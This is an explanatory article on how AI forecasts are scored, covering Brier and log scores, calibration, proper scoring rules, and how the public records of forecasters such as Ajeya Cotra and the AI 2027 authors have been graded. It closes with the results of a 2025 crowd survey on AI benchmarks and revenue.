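# Track records, calibration and public bets in forecasting AI

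## How is a forecast about AI scored?

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, by what date, and with what effects. Researchers, companies, professional forecasters and volunteers on forecasting websites all take part. Here, "AI forecaster" means a person or group that makes such estimates. A program that makes forecasts is called an "AI system that forecasts" and has its own track record.

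Much of the public argument concerns dates, and most of the dates are too far ahead to check. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is a typical case. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives Eli Lifland's median date for the full automation of coding as the early 2030s, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's as 2029. (A forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen before the median date as after it.) Nobody can mark either date right or wrong yet. Metaculus, a website where thousands of volunteers make forecasts, opened the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* in August 2020 and could keep it open until December 2199.

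*AI 2027* also made a nearer-term prediction that AI systems would reach 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) that involves repairing real software faults. The best actual result was 74.5%. This forecast can be scored. Scoring requires a question with a definite answer, a forecast stated as a probability or number, and a rule for calculating a score from the forecast and the answer.

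### From a claim to a question

The forecast "AI will soon do mathematics" can't be scored, because "soon" sets no deadline, "do mathematics" could mean anything from long division to solving open research problems, and nobody has agreed who decides. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, is specific enough to score. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI; its top tier, according to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*, consists of 50 research-level problems. The Manifold question has a deadline in its title, a set of score ranges as possible answers, a named source for the result (the survey publisher AI Digest), and a rule for a score that falls exactly on a boundary. A yes-or-no version would be "Will any AI system score at least 50% on FrontierMath by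 31 December 2025, according to AI Digest?"

A forecasting question *resolves* when someone settles it as yes, no, a number or void, and the written rules for settling it are called its resolution criteria. Small omissions in these rules can matter, such as leaving out which version of a benchmark to use. Epoch AI's audit of FrontierMath corrected errors in 42% of the problems and raised scores across the board, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, so a 50% threshold is easier to reach on the corrected set than on the old one.

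When a forecast is loosely worded, someone has to decide after the event whether it came true. The annual State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the US-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard", and counted this as a hit when the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on one leaderboard, for web development, in July 2026. The wording allows that, but a reader who took the prediction to be about overall leadership would have counted it as a miss. *Hurtling through 2026*, a set of personal predictions, has one criterion that anybody can apply, which is whether an AI system solves the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Another asks for an AI-written text adventure that the author considers as good as a particular favourite, so only the author can apply it. Judgement is hard to remove altogether. The general-AI question on Metaculus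 requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to identify the machine. According to the copy of the criteria on Longterm Wiki, Metaculus's administrators decide whether a given test was good enough.

The probability needs to be a number too. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the Bay of Pigs case. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy allegedly took this to mean a higher probability.

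### Calibration and discrimination

Once many of a forecaster's questions have resolved, the probabilities can be judged on two separate qualities. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

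A forecaster can have one without the other. Take ten AI questions, of which seven resolve yes and three no. Someone who says 70% to all ten has perfect calibration and no discrimination whatever, since the forecasts give no hint of which three will fail. Someone else says 60% to each of the seven that happen and 40% to each of the three that don't. This person has sorted the events perfectly, but the calibration is bad: the "60%" events happen every time and the "40%" events never do. (Ten events are far too few to judge anyone's calibration in practice. They serve only to keep the sums short.)

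Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, saw in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that calibration was not enough. He observed that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0% and 100%, so one also has to know how often a forecaster makes such forecasts.

### The Brier score and the log score

The score that now bears Brier's name takes both qualities into account. In the notation of University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, it is

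$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t-o_t)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of events, $f_t$ the probability that the forecaster gave to event $t$, and $o_t$ the outcome: 1 if it happened, 0 if not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time gets 1, and saying 50% to everything always gives 0.25.

A forecaster who says 90% for each of the ten questions above gets seven squared errors of $0.1^2=0.01$ and three of $0.9^2=0.81$, which average 0.25. A forecaster who says 70% each time gets seven of $0.3^2=0.09$ and three of $0.7^2=0.49$, which average 0.21.

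The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, averaged over the questions. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so a higher score is better.

| Forecasts on the ten questions | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
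| 50% every time | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 60% for the seven that happen, 40% for the three that do not | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 | −0.51 |

The two middle columns come from a way of splitting the Brier score that Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, used on their own data:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{discrimination} + \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

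To calculate calibration error and discrimination, we first group the forecasts that gave the same probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between that probability and the share of the group's events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share $\bar{o}$, averaged in the same way. (Mellers and colleagues call discrimination "resolution", which is unrelated to resolving a question.) The last term, here $0.7\times0.3=0.21$, depends only on the events, so forecasters can't affect it. In this example, the timid sorter gets the best score despite having the worst calibration in the table.

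The first two rows tie on the Brier score but differ on the log score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens, but lowers it from −4.6 to −6.9 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. Metaculus prefers log scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a good deal but barely changes the Brier score. The choice may matter less for comparing groups of forecasters, since Mellers and colleagues reran their main comparisons with the log score and found the same effects.

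Brier scores in older work are easy to misread. Brier summed the squared errors over both outcomes, the event and its absence, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. Tournament studies often keep that scale. On a yes-or-no question, halving the score converts it to the modern scale.

### Why it pays to report what one believes

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect no better score than the one they get by reporting their true beliefs, and *strictly* proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability $p$ and reports $q$. The expected score is

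$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$
$$=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The second term does not depend on the reported probability. The first term is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so any exaggeration or hedging worsens the expected score.

Some plausible rules fail this test. One such rule scores a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened. Metaculus gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. Under this rule, the honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average and the dishonest forecast of 5% scores 0.80, so forecasters would learn to overstate their confidence. Under the log score, the honest forecast scores higher on average, at −0.45 against −0.54.

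A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts from people who want the best average score, but some may want to finish first instead. A contest that rewards only the winner gives entrants a reason to exaggerate, because bold forecasters tend to finish near the top or the bottom, and finishing last is no worse than finishing second. Metaculus calls its prize formula "essentially proper", but only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

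A question such as "Will AI do X before 2030?" can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the end. If a site averaged each forecaster's score over the days until resolution, a forecaster could game it by predicting nearly 100% early on, when the question can only resolve yes, and lowering the forecast later. To prevent this, Metaculus counts the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close as zeros.

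Forecasts of dates and quantities spread probability over a range, so they need another scoring rule. *The continuous ranked probability score*, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits to Matheson and Winkler in 1976, treats such a forecast as a list of yes-or-no forecasts. For a date, one takes the forecast probability that the event will have happened by each day on the calendar, computes the squared error for each day, and adds up the results. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that if the forecaster names a single date with certainty, the score is the size of the miss. A forecaster who is certain of 2030 is off by three years if the event happens in 2033, and one who spreads probability around 2030 can get a lower, and so better, score.

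### Good compared with what?

We can't judge whether a Brier score of 0.21 is good without knowing how hard the questions were. An honest forecaster who knows the exact odds has an expected score equal to the leftover term $p(1-p)$ from the proof above, which is 0.25 on true toss-ups and 0.09 on questions where the odds are nine to one. A forecaster could therefore look nearly three times as good as an equally skilled one by answering easier questions. Mellers and colleagues give the example of rain, which is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson. Gneiting and Raftery write that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. This is a problem wherever forecasters pick their own questions, as the volunteers studied by Mellers and colleagues did, so the researchers standardised the scores within each question before comparing people.

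Forecasts are usually compared with a *baseline*, a simple forecasting method that answers the same questions. Meteorologists use a skill score, which is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than the baseline, and less than 0 for worse ones. Brier's ten published rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the skill score is $1-0.19/0.42$, or about 0.55. This comparison slightly understates the forecaster's skill, because nobody knew the 30% beforehand. A baseline of 20%, guessed from past weather, would have scored 0.44.

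AI has no stable long-run average to serve as a baseline, as the climate does in weather forecasting, so the choice of baseline is open to argument. The weakest candidate is a forecast of 50% on every question, which Metaculus acknowledges is easy to beat. A "no change" baseline assumes that today's best score will still be the best at the deadline. Even though AI moves fast, this baseline would have beaten *AI 2027* on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* started from 72% and its forecast missed by 10.5 points, while repeating the 72% would have missed by 2.5. One benchmark over a few months is thin evidence, though. On FrontierMath the result was the opposite, and the Manifold question above exists because AI systems had already exceeded the ranges in an earlier version. A trend line, which extends the pace of recent years, is often the fairer baseline for a forecaster who claims insight into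 AI.

The crowd is usually the hardest baseline to beat, because an *aggregate forecast*, such as the median of everyone's answers, is less noisy than most of the individual forecasts in it. Metaculus' Peer score compares a forecaster with the others on the same question by averaging the differences between the forecaster's log score and each of theirs. Anyone can do respectably by copying the crowd's forecast, so many Metaculus tournaments hide it for an initial period.

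### Where superforecasters come from

Much of today's practice of scoring human judgement goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) earned him a reputation as a sceptic about experts, though Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* records that he had already found some exceptional people. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran forecasting tournaments among university teams on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which won every year.

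After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, into five teams and called them *superforecasters*. They were generalists, chosen for past accuracy rather than subject knowledge. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as would be expected if their earlier results had been luck. On Brier's 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, they scored 0.25 in the first week of a question, against 0.40 for ordinary teams with training in probability. In the last week they scored 0.07, against 0.16 for those teams.

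It is less clear how much of the gap was due to talent. The superforecasters also worked with one another and put in more effort, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. The conditions also suited learning, since questions stayed open for 102 days on average and the forecasters saw their scores. Mellers and colleagues note that earlier research had found good calibration among weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who also get clear and repeated feedback. Someone who forecasts human-level AI for 2040 will wait years for any feedback on that forecast.

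## How does a forecaster build a public record on AI?

Someone who expects human-level AI in 2040 can build a track record by answering questions that resolve before then. The usual ways are to forecast on a platform that scores forecasts, to enter a yearly survey with fixed questions, or to publish dated predictions and later grade them or have someone else grade them.

A platform such as Metaculus keeps the strictest record. It stores every probability along with when the forecaster entered it, and its staff resolve the questions. Switching to 95% at the last minute gains almost nothing, because the platform averages scores over time. But forecasters choose which questions to answer. If someone has a good average over sixty questions, we still don't know how many others they looked at and skipped, and someone who does badly under a username never has to mention the account.

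A survey gives forecasters little choice about which questions they answer or when. In December 2024 the forecasting group Sage ran one about the coming year, with five questions on benchmarks, four on the risk categories that OpenAI uses for its own models, one on revenue and one on public opinion. Everyone faced the same questions at about the same time. But eleven answers a year provide very little evidence about a forecaster's calibration, and the survey doesn't record later changes of mind.

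Forecasters who publish their own predictions can cover whatever they care about, but they also choose the wording and grade the results themselves. Outside graders solve the problem of self-grading but create another, because they choose which predictions to grade.

| Route | What goes on record | Who judges | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored platform | Every probability, with its date | The platform's staff | Skipped questions; the person behind a username |
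| Yearly survey | One set of answers to shared questions | The organisers | Later changes of mind; anything the organisers didn't ask |
| Self-published predictions | Whatever the forecaster wrote down | The forecaster | Vague wording, forgotten failures, lenient marking |
| Third-party grading | The claims that the grader collected | The grader | Forecasts that nobody collected; criteria written after the event |

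Some people claim a good record without having any of these. In 2022 a forecaster writing as Jotto999 objected to this in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, mainly criticising Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky had mocked the Metaculus crowd for slowly moving towards a view of AI progress that he had held for years. Jotto999 complained that Yudkowsky had no comparable scored record, so nobody could check whether he forecast better than the crowd.

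Yudkowsky has two reasonable defences, but neither amounts to a track record. The first is that he had published his general view long before, and anybody could look up the dates. The second is that a crowd whose forecast keeps moving in the same direction is making some kind of mistake, because forecasters who can predict their next move should make it now. However, the question about general AI had not resolved, so although the crowd had moved closer to Yudkowsky, events had not proved either of them right. His essays were also not a list of questions with probabilities, so a critic could not use them to count his misses as well as his hits.

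### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has built her public record through a survey and her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She entered the Sage survey on 13 December 2024 and reportedly came third of 421. But in her own review on the blog, she found that she had been too bullish about nearly every benchmark and much too bearish about revenue. She expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue times twelve) to rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it rose to $30.5 billion.

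A forecaster can rank high and still miss badly, because a rank only compares them with the other entrants, who as a group also overestimated a benchmark and underestimated revenue.

Cotra's treatment of the revenue miss is a good example of how to grade oneself. She had misread the question as asking about total revenue for the year, which did come out close to $17 billion. She rejected this excuse because she had probably made her forecast by multiplying Sage's figure for 2024, which was annualised in the same way as the answer. A better excuse is that Sage's figure may have been too low. A friend of hers put the 2024 figure at about $6.4 billion. The same multiple would then have given roughly $24 billion, which is still too low, but by much less.

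She was too bullish on every benchmark except FrontierMath. About a week after she entered her forecast, OpenAI announced a model that raised the best score from around 2% to around 24%. She could have updated her forecast the same day on a forecasting platform, but a survey entry is fixed.

In January 2026 she published a new set of forecasts, this time with a range around most of the numbers. Three of the forecasts can already be compared with data.

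The first concerns METR's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system completes about half the time. The longest on record in January was 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, which also solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. By early March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative, and in Planned Obsolescence (2026) she guessed the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours.

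This was a change of mind and not yet a miss, since the question had not resolved. It may never resolve properly. The range of statistical uncertainty around the 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66, because METR had too few long tasks. In its May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. Cotra had partly foreseen this, as her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately. There is also the question of which forecast should count. A platform would score the 24 hours for the weeks that it stood and the 100 hours for the rest of the year. On a blog, readers can remember whichever turns out better. (They can also note that the forecaster works for the organisation that does the measuring.)

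Her second forecast was a median of 169 for the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 37 benchmarks. The top score in January was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her median was almost exactly on the trend line. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that OpenAI model a score of 167. Her forecast therefore looks good, but if it comes true, simply extending the trend would have worked about as well.

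The third was a median of $110 billion for the three companies' annualised revenue in December 2026, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. In August, Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* and The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* reported run rates that add up to about $105 billion without xAI. These press figures are unaudited, but with four months of growth to come, her median is probably too low for the second year in a row. This time, though, the result should fall well inside her range.

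### Ten tasks and a disputed maths paper

Cotra also listed ten tasks for 2026. She gave AI systems about an 80% chance of completing each of the five easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. If her forecasts are well calibrated, AI systems should complete about four of the easier tasks and about one of the harder ones. In August she reviewed the list in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI systems, Fable and Sol.

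AI systems had clearly completed two of the easier tasks. They had finished Pokémon games, and several had earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, solving even the hardest problem. They had probably also made a passable visual novel (a simple game told through text and pictures). It was unclear whether they had organised a child's birthday party. Fable thought somebody had probably used AI to do this without documenting it, Sol thought not, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. AI systems had not yet made a coherent four-minute video but seemed on track to do so. Of the harder tasks, they had clearly not organised a wedding, matched top players at a new strategy game or written an excellent text adventure, and Cotra had seen no festival-quality film made by AI.

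The fifth of the harder tasks was to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs that software had checked, but several people told Cotra that the systems could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. She called the forecast ambiguous and felt that AI had beaten it "in spirit". She had given the task a 20% chance, so her Brier score on it would be 0.04 for a "no" and 0.64 for a "yes", where lower is better. Her original wording required a paper, so the strict answer in August was "not yet", but she leaned towards "yes" even though it would worsen her score.

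She concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but warned against applying this result directly to larger questions. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI systems. The same bias affects anyone who prefers questions that can be graded. The creator of the Manifold market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* promises to avoid questions that nobody could resolve accurately. That is sensible, but the resulting record covers revenue and computing power better than, say, whether AI systems have the goals their makers intended.

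Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research becomes almost fully automated in 2026, meaning that the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and see progress slow by less than 25%. No company will try this, so someone will have to estimate whether the forecast came true. The closest evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the speed-up came from their use of AI as an assistant. That falls short of Cotra's milestone, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which limits how far outsiders can check the assessment.

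Neither of Cotra's yearly reviews covers her best-known work, an older model of when transformative AI would arrive. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project grading quotes a retrospective on that model. According to the retrospective, she came close on company spending and the falling price of computation, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the true figure was 200%. She had said she was least sure of this part of the model.

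### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next five years in AI. It is very highly regarded. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got everything right, then lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as he predicted. AI first beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. AI-generated propaganda did not increase when he expected, and he has since acknowledged that it has been less effective than he feared.

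Events moved faster than he had predicted in two of these three cases, although his critics usually accuse him of expecting too much too soon. But this assessment comes from a collaborator, the blogger Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the essay, because it is a story and not a list of probabilities.

There is also a selection problem, because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and few readers go back to the pieces that turned out wrong. An essay that became famous for being right is weaker evidence of skill than an equally good one by someone we had picked out beforehand. How much weaker depends on how many comparable essays there were and how surprising its claims would have seemed to well-informed people at the time, both of which are hard to reconstruct now.

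### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

*AI 2027* does contain numbers. In February 2026 its authors used 15 of them to ask how fast the world was moving compared with their scenario, on data up to the end of 2025. They express the answer as a *pace*. In outline, it is

$$\text{pace}=\frac{\text{time the scenario took to reach the present level}}{\text{time the world took to reach it}}$$

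Suppose the scenario has a company reaching some level of revenue six months after publication, and the real company takes nine months. The pace is then $6/9$, or 67%. A pace of 100% means that events are on schedule.

The pace can then be used to stretch the rest of the scenario. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and placed the run from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months later. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 49 months, which moves the run to between late 2027 and mid-2029. (The authors then adjusted these dates for other reasons.)

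The AI Futures Project's headline figure was 65%, but another grader could have reported 84% from the same 15 predictions. Seven of them concern computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Averaging within each category first, so that computing power counts as a single item, gives an overall pace between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred the first method, which gives the less flattering result, because it thinks, reasonably, that computing power is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than capabilities are.

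It was unclear what the forecast for coding time horizons had been, because the forecasters had shared a graph of their model's predictions that contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model without the error. The second figure may be more useful for judging the model, but a public record has to rest on what the forecaster published, so 66% is the fairer grade.

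The lowest grade was 17%, for *uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up research on AI software. In the newsletter Second Thoughts, an outside reviewer argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, since the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied that the number was misleading because they had overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote *AI 2027*. By the end of 2025, their estimate of uplift had only reached about the scenario's starting value. The formula above counts this as almost no progress, even though uplift had grown at about the rate they expected.

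Their explanation is convincing, but it also shows that the authors were grading one of their own estimates against another, because nobody observes uplift directly. A second grade was corrected in the same exchange. The reviewer had quoted 80% for revenue, but that figure was the average of revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, and company valuation, which was at 44%.

By August the grade had risen. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. Some of the rise may reflect faster progress during 2026, but the two grades don't measure the same thing. The update removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also left out a prediction about Chinese computing power for lack of data, and split uplift into separate figures for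 public and internal AI systems. The forecasters' biggest error was now on how prominent AI had become in the public's mind, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better way to measure it. They may be right to wonder, but forecasters are more likely to doubt a measure when it has gone against them.

Then in November METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If METR is right, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote, AI-driven acceleration is five months *ahead* of the scenario (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*). That part of the forecast had scored 17% in February. The estimate covers only one company and METR stresses its uncertainty, but such a large change should make us wary of any single grade.

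### Why self-grading is a weakness

None of this suggests that the authors were dishonest. They published a spreadsheet of their predictions and disclosed each change, and several of their choices made them look worse. But they had to decide which predictions to count, how to group them, what to do about a faulty graph, and what to accept as evidence. Each choice was defensible, but together they could move the result by tens of percentage points. The authors also use the pace as one input to their current forecasts, so they have a stake in what it turns out to be.

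Verbal predictions leave still more room for interpretation. AI 2027 described AI systems in 2025 that "function more like employees", and the AI Futures Project graded this as fairly accurate in a later post. It also judged that AI's ability to help with biological weapons was on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. A commenter on the post objected that the companies' own statements were more tentative. Anthropic, for instance, had said only that it could not rule out needing stronger safeguards.

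Another reader had expected from the scenario that a company would keep its best model to itself for at least four months and make great progress internally, but customers now seemed to get the best coding systems after about one month. One of the authors agreed and admitted that he had forgotten to mention it. Forecasters can omit failures from a record without meaning to hide them, which is a good reason to grade forecasts in public, where readers can point out what is missing.

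Another protection is to fix the list of predictions and the review dates in advance, so that the forecaster can't quietly drop a failure. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight on 1 January 2018. He promised to review the same list every New Year's Day until 2050, and the latest edition of his *Predictions Scorecard* dates from January 2026.

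But the form of his predictions also introduces a bias. He often predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, and sometimes that it will not happen in his lifetime. A prediction of "no earlier than 2021" counts as right even if the event happens nearly two decades later, in 2040, so a cautious forecaster can build up many successes this way. The natural comparison is therefore the "no change" baseline from the previous section. A sceptic deserves the most credit for predictions that well-informed people disputed when he made them.

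### Grading by outsiders

Outside graders have no reputation to protect in the forecasts they grade, but they also make mistakes. *Checking in on AI-2027*, one of several outside assessments of *AI 2027*, concluded that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September, "late by weeks, not months". A reader then noticed that the grader had used scores from a newer version of one benchmark. The grader corrected the post but maintained that the two versions were interchangeable. The verdict is also less favorable than it sounds. August was only about four months after *AI 2027* was published, so a one-month delay means that progress ran at about 80% of the predicted pace, which isn't so far from the authors' own grade.

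The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers many forecasters. Its issue of 15 August 2026 lists 12 claims, five of which had been resolved. The one hit was the prediction that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were claims by Geoffrey Hinton that radiologists would soon be obsolete, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code, and by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, along with a claim by Elon Musk.

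The Ledger's stated aim is to log "the loudest public predictions about AI", which are not typical, so its 20% hit rate doesn't show how often AI forecasters are right in general. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 95 unremarkable predictions at 90% and five spectacular ones at 20%, about 86 of the hundred should come true. A journalist who writes down only the spectacular ones would find one hit in five. Some claims also become famous *because* they failed, and collectors are most likely to remember those.

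This doesn't excuse everyone on the list. Hinton said in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that wording doesn't fit a 20% chance. But the ratio describes this collection of claims, not AI forecasters in general. It isn't even one person's track record, since the five settled claims come from five people. The sample is also tiny. If we treated the claims as random draws, one hit in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

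The grading of individual claims also needs checking. Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than radiologists, and advised that we stop training them. The Ledger instead tested whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and its main evidence is that their number in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That is strong evidence against the advice, but it doesn't settle whether the software could read scans better than a radiologist, because hospitals might keep hiring radiologists for many other reasons. Two AI systems independently checked the Ledger's verdict and agreed with it, but they applied the same test, so their agreement doesn't show that it was the right one.

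The single hit has a similar problem. The Ledger credits it to Yudkowsky, who had a bet on the question with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A person can take one side of a bet just because the odds are favourable, so winning doesn't show that he expected the event to happen. A table of hits and misses leaves out the odds. The Ledger also marks Altman's claim about AI agents joining the workforce as a miss, while *AI 2027* gave itself a pass for its claim that AI systems would function more like employees in the same year. The two claims aren't identical, but they are close enough to suggest that the result depended in good part on who judged it.

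Graders can limit their own discretion by deciding what evidence will count before they see it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. For each verdict, the grader states what evidence would reverse it. "On track" is still a forecast by the grader, but readers will be able to check it against that evidence.

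Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 but left the term vague. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the term precisely enough for the prediction to be proved true or false, and puts the chance of it coming true on time at around 6%. The essay gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls it unfortunate that the company made no intermediate predictions, which would have let people start checking before 2027.

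## How accurate have crowds been on AI questions that have come due?

Crowds that answer questions set by someone else provide a cleaner test than forecasters who choose what to publish. On AI questions, crowds have generally beaten simple baselines, though by a modest margin on yes-or-no questions. In the best recent test, they predicted benchmark results much better than revenue or public opinion.

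That test is the survey for 2025 that Sage published through AI Digest and Ajeya Cotra entered. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, counts 421 respondents. Most came through social media and AI Digest's newsletter, so they don't represent the public or AI researchers. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half the respondents expected *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. This group was probably more likely than most to expect too much of AI in 2025.

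The table shows the median forecasts. The last column is the forecast change divided by the actual change, so 1 is a perfect forecast and anything lower means the crowd expected too little change.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast change ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
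| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (problems from professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 8.9 |

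A forecast of "no change" would have beaten the crowd on only one of these questions, the one about public concern. It would have come close on SWE-bench Verified, missing by 9.2 points compared with the crowd's 7.1.

The nearly perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3, the model that came too late for Cotra's entry, while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so pooling the two groups gave a better forecast than either had made. On OSWorld, a correction made after Epoch AI published its analysis raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the crowd's error. The benchmark's makers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the first and last scores do not measure quite the same thing.

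A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On Cybench, several did not extend the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on hacking tasks because these would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some reasoned that companies were working hard on the benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly after a slow start. Epoch AI finds these arguments broadly right and is slightly puzzled that scores stopped near 80%. Together, the models it had tested could solve 87% of the problems, but no single model scored that high.

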